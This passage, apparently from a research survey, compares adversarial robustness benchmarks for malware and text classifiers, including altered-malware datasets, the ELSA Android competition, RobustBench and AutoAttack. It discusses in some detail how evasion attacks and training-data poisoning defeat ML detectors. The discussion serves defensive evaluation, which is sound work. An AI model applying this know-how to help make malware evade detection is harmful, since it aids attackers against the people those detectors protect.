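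A maintained library still helps considerably. Košťál and Jureček also used four attack tools from outside it, and found that most such tools needed outdated software and some froze or contained bugs. They had to modify several to produce altered programs in large numbers.

### A stored set built against EMBER

In May 2026, Košťál and Jureček released two datasets of altered Windows malware, described in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*. One has 44,347 programs labelled by family, and the other has 33,596 labelled by type, such as trojan or spyware. Unlike the feature-only datasets, the release includes the programs themselves, so other researchers can run them.

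Five attack tools, one of them in two configurations, produced the altered programs. Košťál and Jureček kept at most one version of each original. They usually chose the one with the lowest score from EMBER, a detector trained on the 2018 edition of the dataset of that name, and preferred versions that had not grown by more than half. The headline evasion rates of 98.35% and 92.20% cover only the programs that EMBER detected before the attack:

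| | Family set | Type set |
|---|---|---|
| Altered programs in the set | 44,347 | 33,596 |
| Originals that EMBER detected | 18,750 | 25,204 |
| Detected originals whose altered version evaded EMBER | 18,441 (98.35%) | 23,239 (92.20%) |
| Those versions as a share of the whole set | 42% | 69% |
| Originals that EMBER missed but whose altered version it detected | 3,001 | 218 |

More than half of the programs in the family set are therefore not adversarial examples against EMBER, mostly because EMBER also failed to detect the originals. Each program comes with its EMBER scores, so researchers can filter them out.

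The evasion rates also combine the results of five tools. The tools produced 106,394 candidates for the family set, about 2.4 for each program in it, and Košťál and Jureček kept the best. An attacker with all five tools might achieve 98.35% against EMBER, but one with a single tool would probably do worse.

EMBER was an easy target. It detected only 42.1% of the original samples in the family set, while EMBER2024's detector caught 97.6%. Every tool that Košťál and Jureček tried against the newer detector had difficulty evading it. They took their threshold for EMBER from tests on the 2017 edition, where it gave a false positive rate below 0.1%, but did not check that the threshold kept the rate that low for the 2018 model.

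The programs in the final type set, which were chosen by their EMBER scores, were not very effective against ten leading antivirus products, although some of the tools had done much better against certain products. Košťál and Jureček attribute the weak results to the way they chose the programs. A new detector's score on the set would therefore depend partly on whether it shares EMBER's weaknesses. As with the stored text examples, a good score would not show how well the detector resists a direct attack.

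Košťál and Jureček did not test whether the altered programs still work. They relied on the tools making changes meant to preserve behaviour, but acknowledged that the results can be faulty. One tool, Pesidious, returned the same file for different inputs 332 times in the family set and 2,143 times in the type set. They removed those files, but programs with less obvious faults may remain.

The stored set is useful as an easy first test of a detector and as training data, but researchers need benign files from elsewhere to measure false alarms. In the poisoning experiment on the family set, the share of altered programs that evaded the retrained detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8% when altered malware mislabelled as benign made up only 0.5% of the training data.

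### The ELSA competition

The most complete of these benchmarks comes from the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), an EU project. In *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues describe it as a test of detectors that serve as a first line of defence. The four organisers, from the University of Cagliari and the Italian consortium CINI, held the competition at the IEEE SaTML conference in April 2025. One of them, Battista Biggio, also co-developed secml-malware.

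Entrants submitted detectors, and the benchmark supplied the attacks. The training set has 75,000 Android apps from 2017 to 2019, with nine benign apps for each malicious one. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, give the rules for the three tracks:

| | Track 1 | Track 2 | Track 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Altered feature vectors | Altered apps | Newer apps, no attack |
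| Features | Drebin's, or some of them | Entrant's choice | Entrant's choice |
| Test apps | 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious, from 2020 to 2022 | Same as Track 1 | Four rounds of 25,000, from 2020 to 2022 |
| FPR limit | 1% | 1% | None |
| Winning metric | Share of malware detected after up to 100 changes | Share of malware detected after up to 100 changes | Area under time (AUT) |

AUT averages the F1 score over time. If $F_1, \dots, F_4$ are the F1 scores in the four rounds, then

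$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{k=1}^{3} \frac{F_k + F_{k+1}}{2}.$$

The metric weights the first and last rounds half as much as the two in the middle, so a detector's performance on the newest apps counts relatively little.

The attacks in Tracks 1 and 2 are genetic algorithms guided by the detector's score. In Track 1, the attacker knows the features and can add any of them, but can remove only certain kinds. In Track 2, the attacker knows neither the model nor its features. A program tests each possible change on a copy of the app, and the attack may use only the changes that cause no build errors.

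These are the main results, with false alarms calculated from the published rates:

| Detector | False alarms in 5,000 benign apps | Malware detected, no attack | Track 1, up to 100 changes | Track 2, up to 100 changes | Track 3, AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 49 | 78.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% (unofficial) | 0.782 |
| SecSVM (baseline) | 22 | 75.4% | 5.4% | 11.7% | 0.771 |
| SVM-CB | 41 | 75.4% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 0.760 |
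| C-PCT | 20 | 59.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% | 0.616 |
| Drebin (baseline) | 18 | 77.3% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.793 |

DeepTrust, by Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, won Track 1. Under attack, it caught 249 of the 1,250 malicious apps. The next best detector, SecSVM, a linear classifier with more even weights than Drebin's, caught 68. DeepTrust's developers describe this as a 266% improvement, but the attack still hid about three-quarters of the malware that DeepTrust would otherwise have caught.

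The results also show that the organisers were right to keep the tracks separate, because a single overall score would have hidden how differently the same detector performed across them. Drebin's original method had the best score in Track 3, although the Track 1 attack reduced its detection rate to zero. C-PCT, a neural network designed for repeated retraining, had the best official result in Track 2 but the worst AUT of the five.

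The FPR limit also mattered. DeepTrust qualified with 49 false alarms, one below the maximum of 50. One of its two networks, used alone, caught more malware after up to 25 changes (47.0%, compared with 43.3% for DeepTrust), but its 85 false alarms would have disqualified it.

However, detectors that meet the same FPR limit can still have different FPRs. SecSVM had fewer than half as many false alarms as DeepTrust, so with a lower threshold it could have caught more malware and still met the limit. This difference probably doesn't explain most of DeepTrust's lead, but comparing the detectors at equal FPRs would show how much of the lead remains.

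Entrants ran the tests themselves with code from the organisers and submitted their results, according to ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*. This spares the organisers much computation, but entrants could adjust a detector after seeing its test results, which AdvGLUE's hidden test set was meant to prevent.

The competition also compared only a few methods. The papers that introduced SecSVM, SVM-CB and C-PCT each have at least one organiser as an author, so DeepTrust was the only new method in the table from an outside group.

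### What the fixed attacks leave untested

A fixed attack gives every detector the same test, but it can't adapt to a particular defence. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues chose the settings for DeepTrust's training partly by how well the detector resisted attacks with up to 25, 50 and 100 changes, the same limits as in Track 1. This is sensible preparation for the competition, but it makes the result weaker evidence of how well DeepTrust would resist other attacks.

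DeepTrust's design could also make it look stronger than it is against an attack guided by its score. It uses two networks in turn. If the first network gives an app a score of at least 0.78, DeepTrust returns that score. If not, and the second network's score is at least 0.5, it returns the second score. Otherwise, it usually returns the first network's score, though an anomaly check can change this. A final score of 0.5 or more means "malicious".

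Suppose a change lowers the first network's score for an app from 0.80 to 0.70, while the second network's score stays at 0.95. The attacker sees the final score rise from 0.80 to 0.95. A genetic algorithm would tend to reject this change, even though it brings the app closer to fooling the first network.

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues intend this effect. They argue that an attacker who can't tell which network produced the score will find it harder to search for useful changes. But an attacker who knew the design could account for the jump, and neither track includes such an attacker.

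DeepTrust's result in Track 2 is hard to interpret for the same reason. It caught only about 8 fewer of 979 malware apps under attack than without one. The two networks may be hard to fool with changes to actual apps, or the score may have given the search too little guidance. An attack designed for DeepTrust would help decide between these explanations.

Neither track varies the set of permitted changes, so a detector that does well in Track 2 might still fail against a new set, as detectors did in McFadden and colleagues' tests. Under the rules, a Track 1 attacker has unlimited access to the model, but the attack stops after a fixed number of iterations, so a longer search might succeed more often.

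Track 2 may overstate attackers' success in one respect. Its check for build errors shows only that the changes don't damage the file, although Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues say it ensures that the altered apps work. Scano and colleagues found in their tests that an app that installs correctly may still have lost its malicious behaviour, so some of the apps that evade detection in Track 2 may be harmless.

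### What each effort fixes

| Effort | Data | Targets | Access | Transformations | Functionality test | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podschwadt and Takabi | Drebin and APDS feature vectors | One network design, trained on each dataset | White-box | Set by each attack | None | Evasion rate, including malware already missed |
| Evasion competition, 2019 and 2020 | 50 Windows programs | Three detectors each year | White-box in 2019, outputs only in 2020 | Contestant's choice | Same indicators of compromise in a sandbox | Points out of 150, with ties decided by time or queries |
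| secml-malware | User's choice | User's choice | Depends on the attack | Set by each attack, but the user supplies any benign content | Left to the user | User's choice |
| Košťál and Jureček's stored sets | 77,943 altered Windows programs | User's choice, but chosen by EMBER score | No new attack | Already made, by five tools | None | User's choice |
| ELSA Track 1 | Android feature vectors | Entrant's detector | Features and scores | Up to 100 changes to features | None | Share of malware detected, with FPR at most 1% |
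| ELSA Track 2 | Android apps | Entrant's detector | Scores | Up to 100 changes that cause no build errors | Build check only | Share of malware detected, with FPR at most 1% |
| ELSA Track 3 | Android apps from later years | Entrant's detector | No attack | None | Not needed | AUT of F1 scores |

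## The argument for shared benchmarks and the objections to it

The argument for shared benchmarks has four premises:

1. Nobody can fairly compare the success rates that different papers report.
2. Researchers can hold the causes of this fixed, such as the data, the targets and the query limit.
3. Holding them fixed changes which methods look best.
4. The gain is worth the cost.

Much of the evidence for and against these premises comes from image classification, which has had a widely used benchmark since 2020. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard of image classifiers, all tested with the same attacks. They think the same principles should apply to text and malware, but that applying them would take expertise from those fields.

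### Comparisons within a single paper

Papers that introduce an attack usually rerun older attacks for comparison, and the researchers choose the code and settings for their rivals' attacks as well as their own. This weakens the objection that readers could rely on those comparisons and ignore results from other papers.

Cinà and colleagues showed how much that choice can matter. They tested 102 implementations of 20 image attacks and allowed each at most 2,000 calls to the model per image. They then compared each attack with an ideal one, which takes the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found for each image. As the permitted size of change grows, the model's accuracy falls, and a better attack leaves a smaller area under that curve. Let $\rho$ be the accuracy without an attack, $\varepsilon_0$ the size of change at which the ideal attack reduces accuracy to zero, and $A$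 and $A^*$ the areas for the real and ideal attacks. The real attack's score is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

For example, if $\rho = 0.9$, $\varepsilon_0 = 10$, $A = 4$ and $A^* = 3$, the score is 5/6, or 83%.

One variant of the APGD attack scored 90.9% on small images with its developers' code and about 26% with the code in ART, a popular library. ART's code restarts five times by default instead of once, so it ran out of calls before it had tried smaller changes. With no limit on the size of the change, the two implementations fooled the models on 100% and 98.8% of images, so success rate alone would not have shown the difference. But in one test on larger images, the developers' code scored 39.1%, while the code in another library, AdvLib, scored 97%. These two used different default loss functions, which measure how close the model is to a mistake.

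The choice of library alone can make an older attack look strong or weak in a paper. Comparisons within a paper are useful, but they don't remove the need for common rules. In text research, TextFooler's published lead over GeneticAttack similarly disappeared under equal constraints.

### Who gets left out when the rules are fixed

Holding the conditions fixed can exclude part of the field. Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that have useful gradients, give the same answer to the same input, and don't run an optimisation procedure each time they classify something, because other designs can make standard attacks fail without being robust. They preferred a reliable test of some models to an unreliable test of all, and promised to relax the rules if better tests appeared.

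These rules work fairly well for images, but they would be a serious problem for malware. They would exclude decision trees, such as the model that was far more robust than MalConv in tests by Ponte and colleagues, and detectors that vote on randomly altered copies of a file. A malware benchmark would have to use attacks that don't need gradients, as the ELSA competition does.

Even a query limit favours some methods over others, as it did with ART's version of APGD. No set of rules is neutral, but readers can see and criticise published rules, which they can't do when every paper has its own unstated conditions.

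### When the attacker adapts

Testing models under fixed conditions changes conclusions about their robustness. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run in sequence, each on the images on which the earlier ones failed. Almost every model had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than its original paper had reported. For a model by Xiao and colleagues, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 18.5%.

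The trouble is that the new conclusions may also be wrong. A fixed list of attacks rewards any defence that stops those attacks, whereas a real attacker would look for a way around it. Let $R(\mathcal{A})$ be the share of inputs that a model labels correctly and that no attack in the list $\mathcal{A}$ can change to a wrong label. Let $R^*$ be the share that would withstand every permitted change. Adding more attacks $\mathcal{B}$ can only lower the result:

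$$R^* \leq R(\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{B}) \leq R(\mathcal{A}).$$

A benchmark can show that a model is weak, but a high score only puts an upper limit on how strong it is. For example, when Croce and colleagues let one of the four attacks restart 30 times instead of once, the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' model fell further, from 18.5% to 7.4%.

Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". Researchers have tuned the default settings of existing attacks against existing defences, so those settings may fail against a new defence for reasons unrelated to its strength. Evaluators should instead ask why the defence might stop an attack and then design an attack to get past it.

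Later results support them. *DRIFT* (2025) tested two older defences that transform an image before classifying it. The defences' accuracy fell below 10% on several networks against attacks that accounted for the transformation. DRIFT's own defence kept 58.7% accuracy on one network against an adaptive version of AutoAttack, though its developers ran that test and someone else may find a better attack.

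The result of an adaptive test also depends on who designs the attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) has language models attack published defences. One defended classifier was 92.3% accurate without an attack. The attack by OpenAI's o1 lowered its accuracy only to 91.9%, a result that on its own would have made the defence look excellent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attack left accuracy at 92.3%, but the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attack lowered it to 0.2%.

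Adaptive attacks alone don't make a good benchmark, because someone has to write them for each defence. An earlier project, RobustML, relied on outside researchers to submit these attacks, and too few did. RobustBench therefore tests every model with AutoAttack but also lets anyone submit a stronger attack, and its leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy found. AutoAttack also gives a warning if its one black-box attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. Such a drop suggests that the gradients are misleading and that the model needs an adaptive test.

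Text and malware benchmarks could use a similar warning. If an attack that uses only labels beats one that uses scores, the scores are probably misleading the search. This check might help with defences such as TTSO++ and DeepTrust, whose scores may give an attack too little guidance. Language models could also make adaptive attacks easier to write. The models tested in *AutoAdvExBench* are several generations old, but they still broke some defences completely.

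### Tuning and ageing

Once a benchmark becomes important, researchers tune their methods to it. Image research had this problem before RobustBench, because many papers tested new attacks on the same two defended models. On the leaderboard for one of them, a model by Madry and colleagues, the top two attacks were 0.03 percentage points apart, or three of the 10,000 test images. A new attack could therefore take first place without being better in general.

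RobustBench offers more than 80 models, which makes it harder to tune an attack to any one of them. A hidden test set, such as AdvGLUE's, makes it harder to tune a defence. Neither measure prevents tuning completely, but researchers without a shared benchmark can tune their methods to data they chose themselves, which is much harder for others to notice.

Benchmarks also go out of date. Croce and colleagues point out that two image contests, in 2017 and 2018, had fixed deadlines and so captured only the best defences of the time. RobustBench still accepts entries, which seems to have kept it relevant. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as the most widely used standard benchmark for robustness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms that AutoAttack is still its standard tool.

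A shared benchmark is harder to maintain for malware than for images because malware changes over time. A detector trained on old apps misses most new malware, so organisers have to replace the benchmark's files regularly, and each replacement breaks the comparison with earlier scores. They could restore the comparison by running a few old detectors on the new files, but someone would have to pay for this work every year. The malware part of the evasion competition seems to have lasted only three years.

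### Help for criminals

Criminals may use what malware researchers release. Attack code is probably more useful to them than altered programs, because antivirus companies can add signatures for a public set of programs, but someone with the code can keep making new ones. There is little direct evidence of how often criminals use released research, so the risk is hard to judge. The phishers whose pages Apruzzese and colleagues examined managed with simple tricks, which suggests that at least some criminals don't need research tools.

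Organisers can reduce the risk by keeping the malware and the attack code on their own server and having entrants submit detectors. But outsiders then can't check the code for faults, and Cinà and colleagues found several in public libraries of image attacks, including some that made attacks crash. Giving files only to approved researchers, as AndroZoo does, is a reasonable compromise. Disarming the malware, as SOREL-20M does, is safer but makes it impossible to test whether modified malware still works.

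### One threat model for everyone

No single threat model suits every user. Carlini and colleagues contrast a spam filter whose attacker can't see the model with a self-driving car whose designers want to know the worst that could happen. RobustBench's best-known test gives the attacker full knowledge of the model and allows each colour value (0 to 255) to change by up to 8.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's changes to images are unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors recognise nearly all the altered images. A system with such a detector would stop most of these attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares ordinary image classifiers and uses weaker attacks because AutoAttack left nearly all the models without special training below 10% accuracy, too low to tell them apart. *VanillaBench* adds that RobustBench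 lists no ordinary models for comparison, so readers can't see how much accuracy a model loses in becoming robust.

Those complaints are mostly about benchmarks with only one setting. A benchmark can have several tracks, as ELSA does, or report accuracy at every size of change, as Cinà and colleagues do, so users can look up the result that applies to them.

Carlini and colleagues also defend simple threat models by arguing that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. This argument is convincing for images, where an attacker can make nearly any small change, but much less so for malware, because a detector may fail only on feature vectors that no program can produce.

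For images, the benefits of RobustBench have probably outweighed these drawbacks. A malware benchmark takes more work and money because it needs new files, secure storage and tests on working programs. It may still be worthwhile, but RobustBench's success doesn't prove that.

### Are text and malware similar enough to share methods?

The three-domain survey suggests transferring text attacks to malware because both kinds of data consist of discrete symbols, which an attacker can insert, delete or replace. The survey also describes a less direct method for text, which is to turn it into continuous numbers and borrow techniques from image research.

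Search methods such as genetic algorithms and greedy search work in both fields because they need only a list of possible changes and some feedback. The changes themselves are less alike. Insertion suits programs, which can carry content they never use, but a reader sees every word added to a review. Replacing words works better for text because English has many near-synonyms. Attacks that use continuous numbers are also harder to apply to malware because of the inverse mapping problem.

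The two fields also need different validity tests, because people can judge whether an altered text keeps its meaning, but researchers have to run an altered program to check that it still works. The survey's suggestion is therefore sound for search methods, but not for permitted changes or validity tests.

### Cheap attacks in three domains

If unrealistic attacks that take little compute could stand in for realistic ones, a shared benchmark could avoid most of the differences between fields. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tests a version of this idea by examining whether training on unrealistic adversarial examples protects a model against realistic attacks. It covers classifiers for text, Windows malware and botnet traffic, which is the network traffic of hijacked computers.

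The time saved could be very large. AIMED, which alters Windows programs and checks in a sandbox that they still work, took 45.3 seconds per example. PGD, a gradient attack that changes only the feature vector, took 0.002 seconds. Among text attacks, TextFooler took 0.7 seconds, and DeepWordBug, which misspells words, took 0.15 seconds.

In each domain, Dyrmishi and colleagues trained one model normally, one with adversarial examples that take little compute to generate, and one with the same number of realistic examples. The low-compute examples came from DeepWordBug for text and from PGD for the other two domains. The team then ran the realistic attack on all three models. The table gives the share of attacked inputs each model still labelled correctly.

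| Dataset | Realistic attack | Normal training | Trained on cheap examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
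| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on adversarial examples that take little compute to generate gave full protection against the botnet attack, partial protection for text and almost none for malware. Using four times as many examples did not help with text or malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried MoEvA2, a slower attack on malware vectors that is designed to obey known rules about the features. All of its examples obeyed those rules, compared with none of PGD's, but training on MoEvA2's examples left accuracy under the AIMED attack at 75.8%.

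They explain the differences by comparing the directions in which the attacks move an example. The cosine similarity between the unrealistic and realistic changes was about 0.9 for text, 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets, and only 0.39 for malware. For botnets, both attacks changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from a particular port.

They also compared how far the attacks move an example, using a measure they call aggressiveness:

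$$\frac{D(x, x')}{D(x, x_{\text{near}})}.$$

Here $D$ is distance and $x_{\text{near}}$ is the nearest original example that the model correctly places in the attacker's target class. For malware, the average was 0.02 for PGD and 42.26 for AIMED. But on the Neris data, it was only about four times higher for FENCE (0.49) than for PGD (0.12), and PGD's examples still gave full protection. Direction therefore seems to matter more than distance, although three domains are too few to establish this.

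The comparison between domains has other weaknesses. The text classifier was a language model, the botnet detector was a simpler neural network and the malware detector was a set of decision trees, and each had a different kind of adversarial training. The Rbot detector was also poor to begin with, with a ROC AUC of 63.5% where guessing gives 50%, so its 100% under attack means little.

The label "realistic" is doubtful for text. Dyrmishi and colleagues classed TextFooler as realistic, although Morris and colleagues had found that it often broke the constraints it was supposed to meet. Dyrmishi's group classed DeepWordBug as unrealistic, partly because a spelling and grammar checker removed 87.4% of its successful examples, compared with 7.3% of TextFooler's. But spammers misspell words on purpose, so DeepWordBug may be closer to what they do. Although the study was designed to treat three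 domains alike, it needed a separate standard of realism for each.

### One protocol for tables of data

Tabular data makes a good test of a common protocol because it comes from many fields and its columns often depend on one another. For example, the total number of bytes sent must equal the number of connections times the average bytes per connection. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) applied one protocol to five datasets, on botnets, credit applications, malware, phishing addresses and survival in intensive care. It expressed each dataset's rules as formulas and attacked every model with the same combination of a gradient attack and a genetic algorithm.

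For phishing addresses, the protocol changed which model looked best. RLN had the highest ordinary accuracy, 94.4%, but its accuracy fell to 10.8% under attack. STG had 93.3% ordinary accuracy and 58.0% under attack. For models with normal training, results against attacks that ignored the rules were unrelated to results against attacks that obeyed them.

The protocol was much less useful for malware. All five normally trained malware models lost at most two percentage points under attack, so Simonetto and colleagues called them completely robust and left them out of the rest of the study. But the malware data came from Dyrmishi and colleagues, and when AIMED altered the actual programs, their own detector missed almost a quarter of the malware it had previously caught. The models were different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a test on vectors can miss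 weaknesses that an attack on programs would find. The malware data had 24,222 features and only seven rules, which can't describe everything a program needs to work.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present AURORA, a tool that scores robustness from 0 to 100, in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*. They tested it on one network intrusion detector with four features. The detector scored 83 against attacks that ignored the rules for valid data and 65 against attacks that obeyed them. Its worst-case scores, which count only the most effective attacks, were 73 when the attacks ignored the rules and 13 when they obeyed them. Silva and colleagues warn that someone who used the wrong attacks could mistake this model for a robust one.

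Ignoring the rules can make a model look weaker or stronger, depending on how a benchmark counts invalid examples. The HopSkipJump attack changed 81.8% of the detector's predictions when it ignored the rules and 42.9% when it obeyed them, so the model looks weaker without the rules if every changed prediction counts equally. AURORA discounts unrealistic examples, which reduces the 81.8% to 0.12% and makes the model look stronger.

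However, nearly all of the gap between 83 and 65, and much of the difference in the worst case, comes from one attack rather than from the rules. The attacks that obeyed the rules included A2PM, which is very effective and had no counterpart in the other group. Without A2PM, the published results give a score of about 82 instead of 65, and a worst case of about 56 instead of 13. Although the benchmark was designed to make testing more realistic, it has the same problem as other fixed attack lists.

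### What the two fields can share

Text and malware research could share a protocol, but they need separate benchmarks. The shared protocol would cover:

- **Reporting rules:** which inputs count, what counts as success, and how to treat failures and repeated tries.
- **Levels of access:** the same named levels in both fields, each stating what the attacker knows and what the target returns.
- **Query accounting:** one method of counting calls to the target. Cinà and colleagues put a counter around the model, which stops an attack at the limit and keeps its best result so far. This needs no change to the attack, and it would work equally well around a spam filter or a malware detector.
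- **Separate tests of search and transformations:** each search method runs with more than one set of permitted changes, alongside a random choice from the same sets.

Other parts have to differ:

| Part | Text | Malware |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Messages, posts and reviews, most of which are safe to share | Dangerous or copyrighted files that need regular replacement |
| Validity test | Readers judge the meaning and the correct label | Researchers run the program and compare its behaviour with the original's |
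| Distance measure | Words or characters changed, or similarity of meaning | Growth in file size or number of changes, if size matters at all |

Cinà and colleagues say that their method could be adapted to malware. Its score depends on a measure of distance, so researchers in each field would first have to agree on one. Even then, a score averaged across text and malware would be meaningless, because changing 10% of a review's words and making a program 10% larger are not equal amounts of change.

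The limits would also have to differ. AIMED took one to two minutes to process each altered program, including the sandbox run. At that rate, an attack that ran the sandbox after each of 2,000 queries would take at least 33 hours on a single program. A malware benchmark should therefore count sandbox runs separately from queries and set a limit for each.
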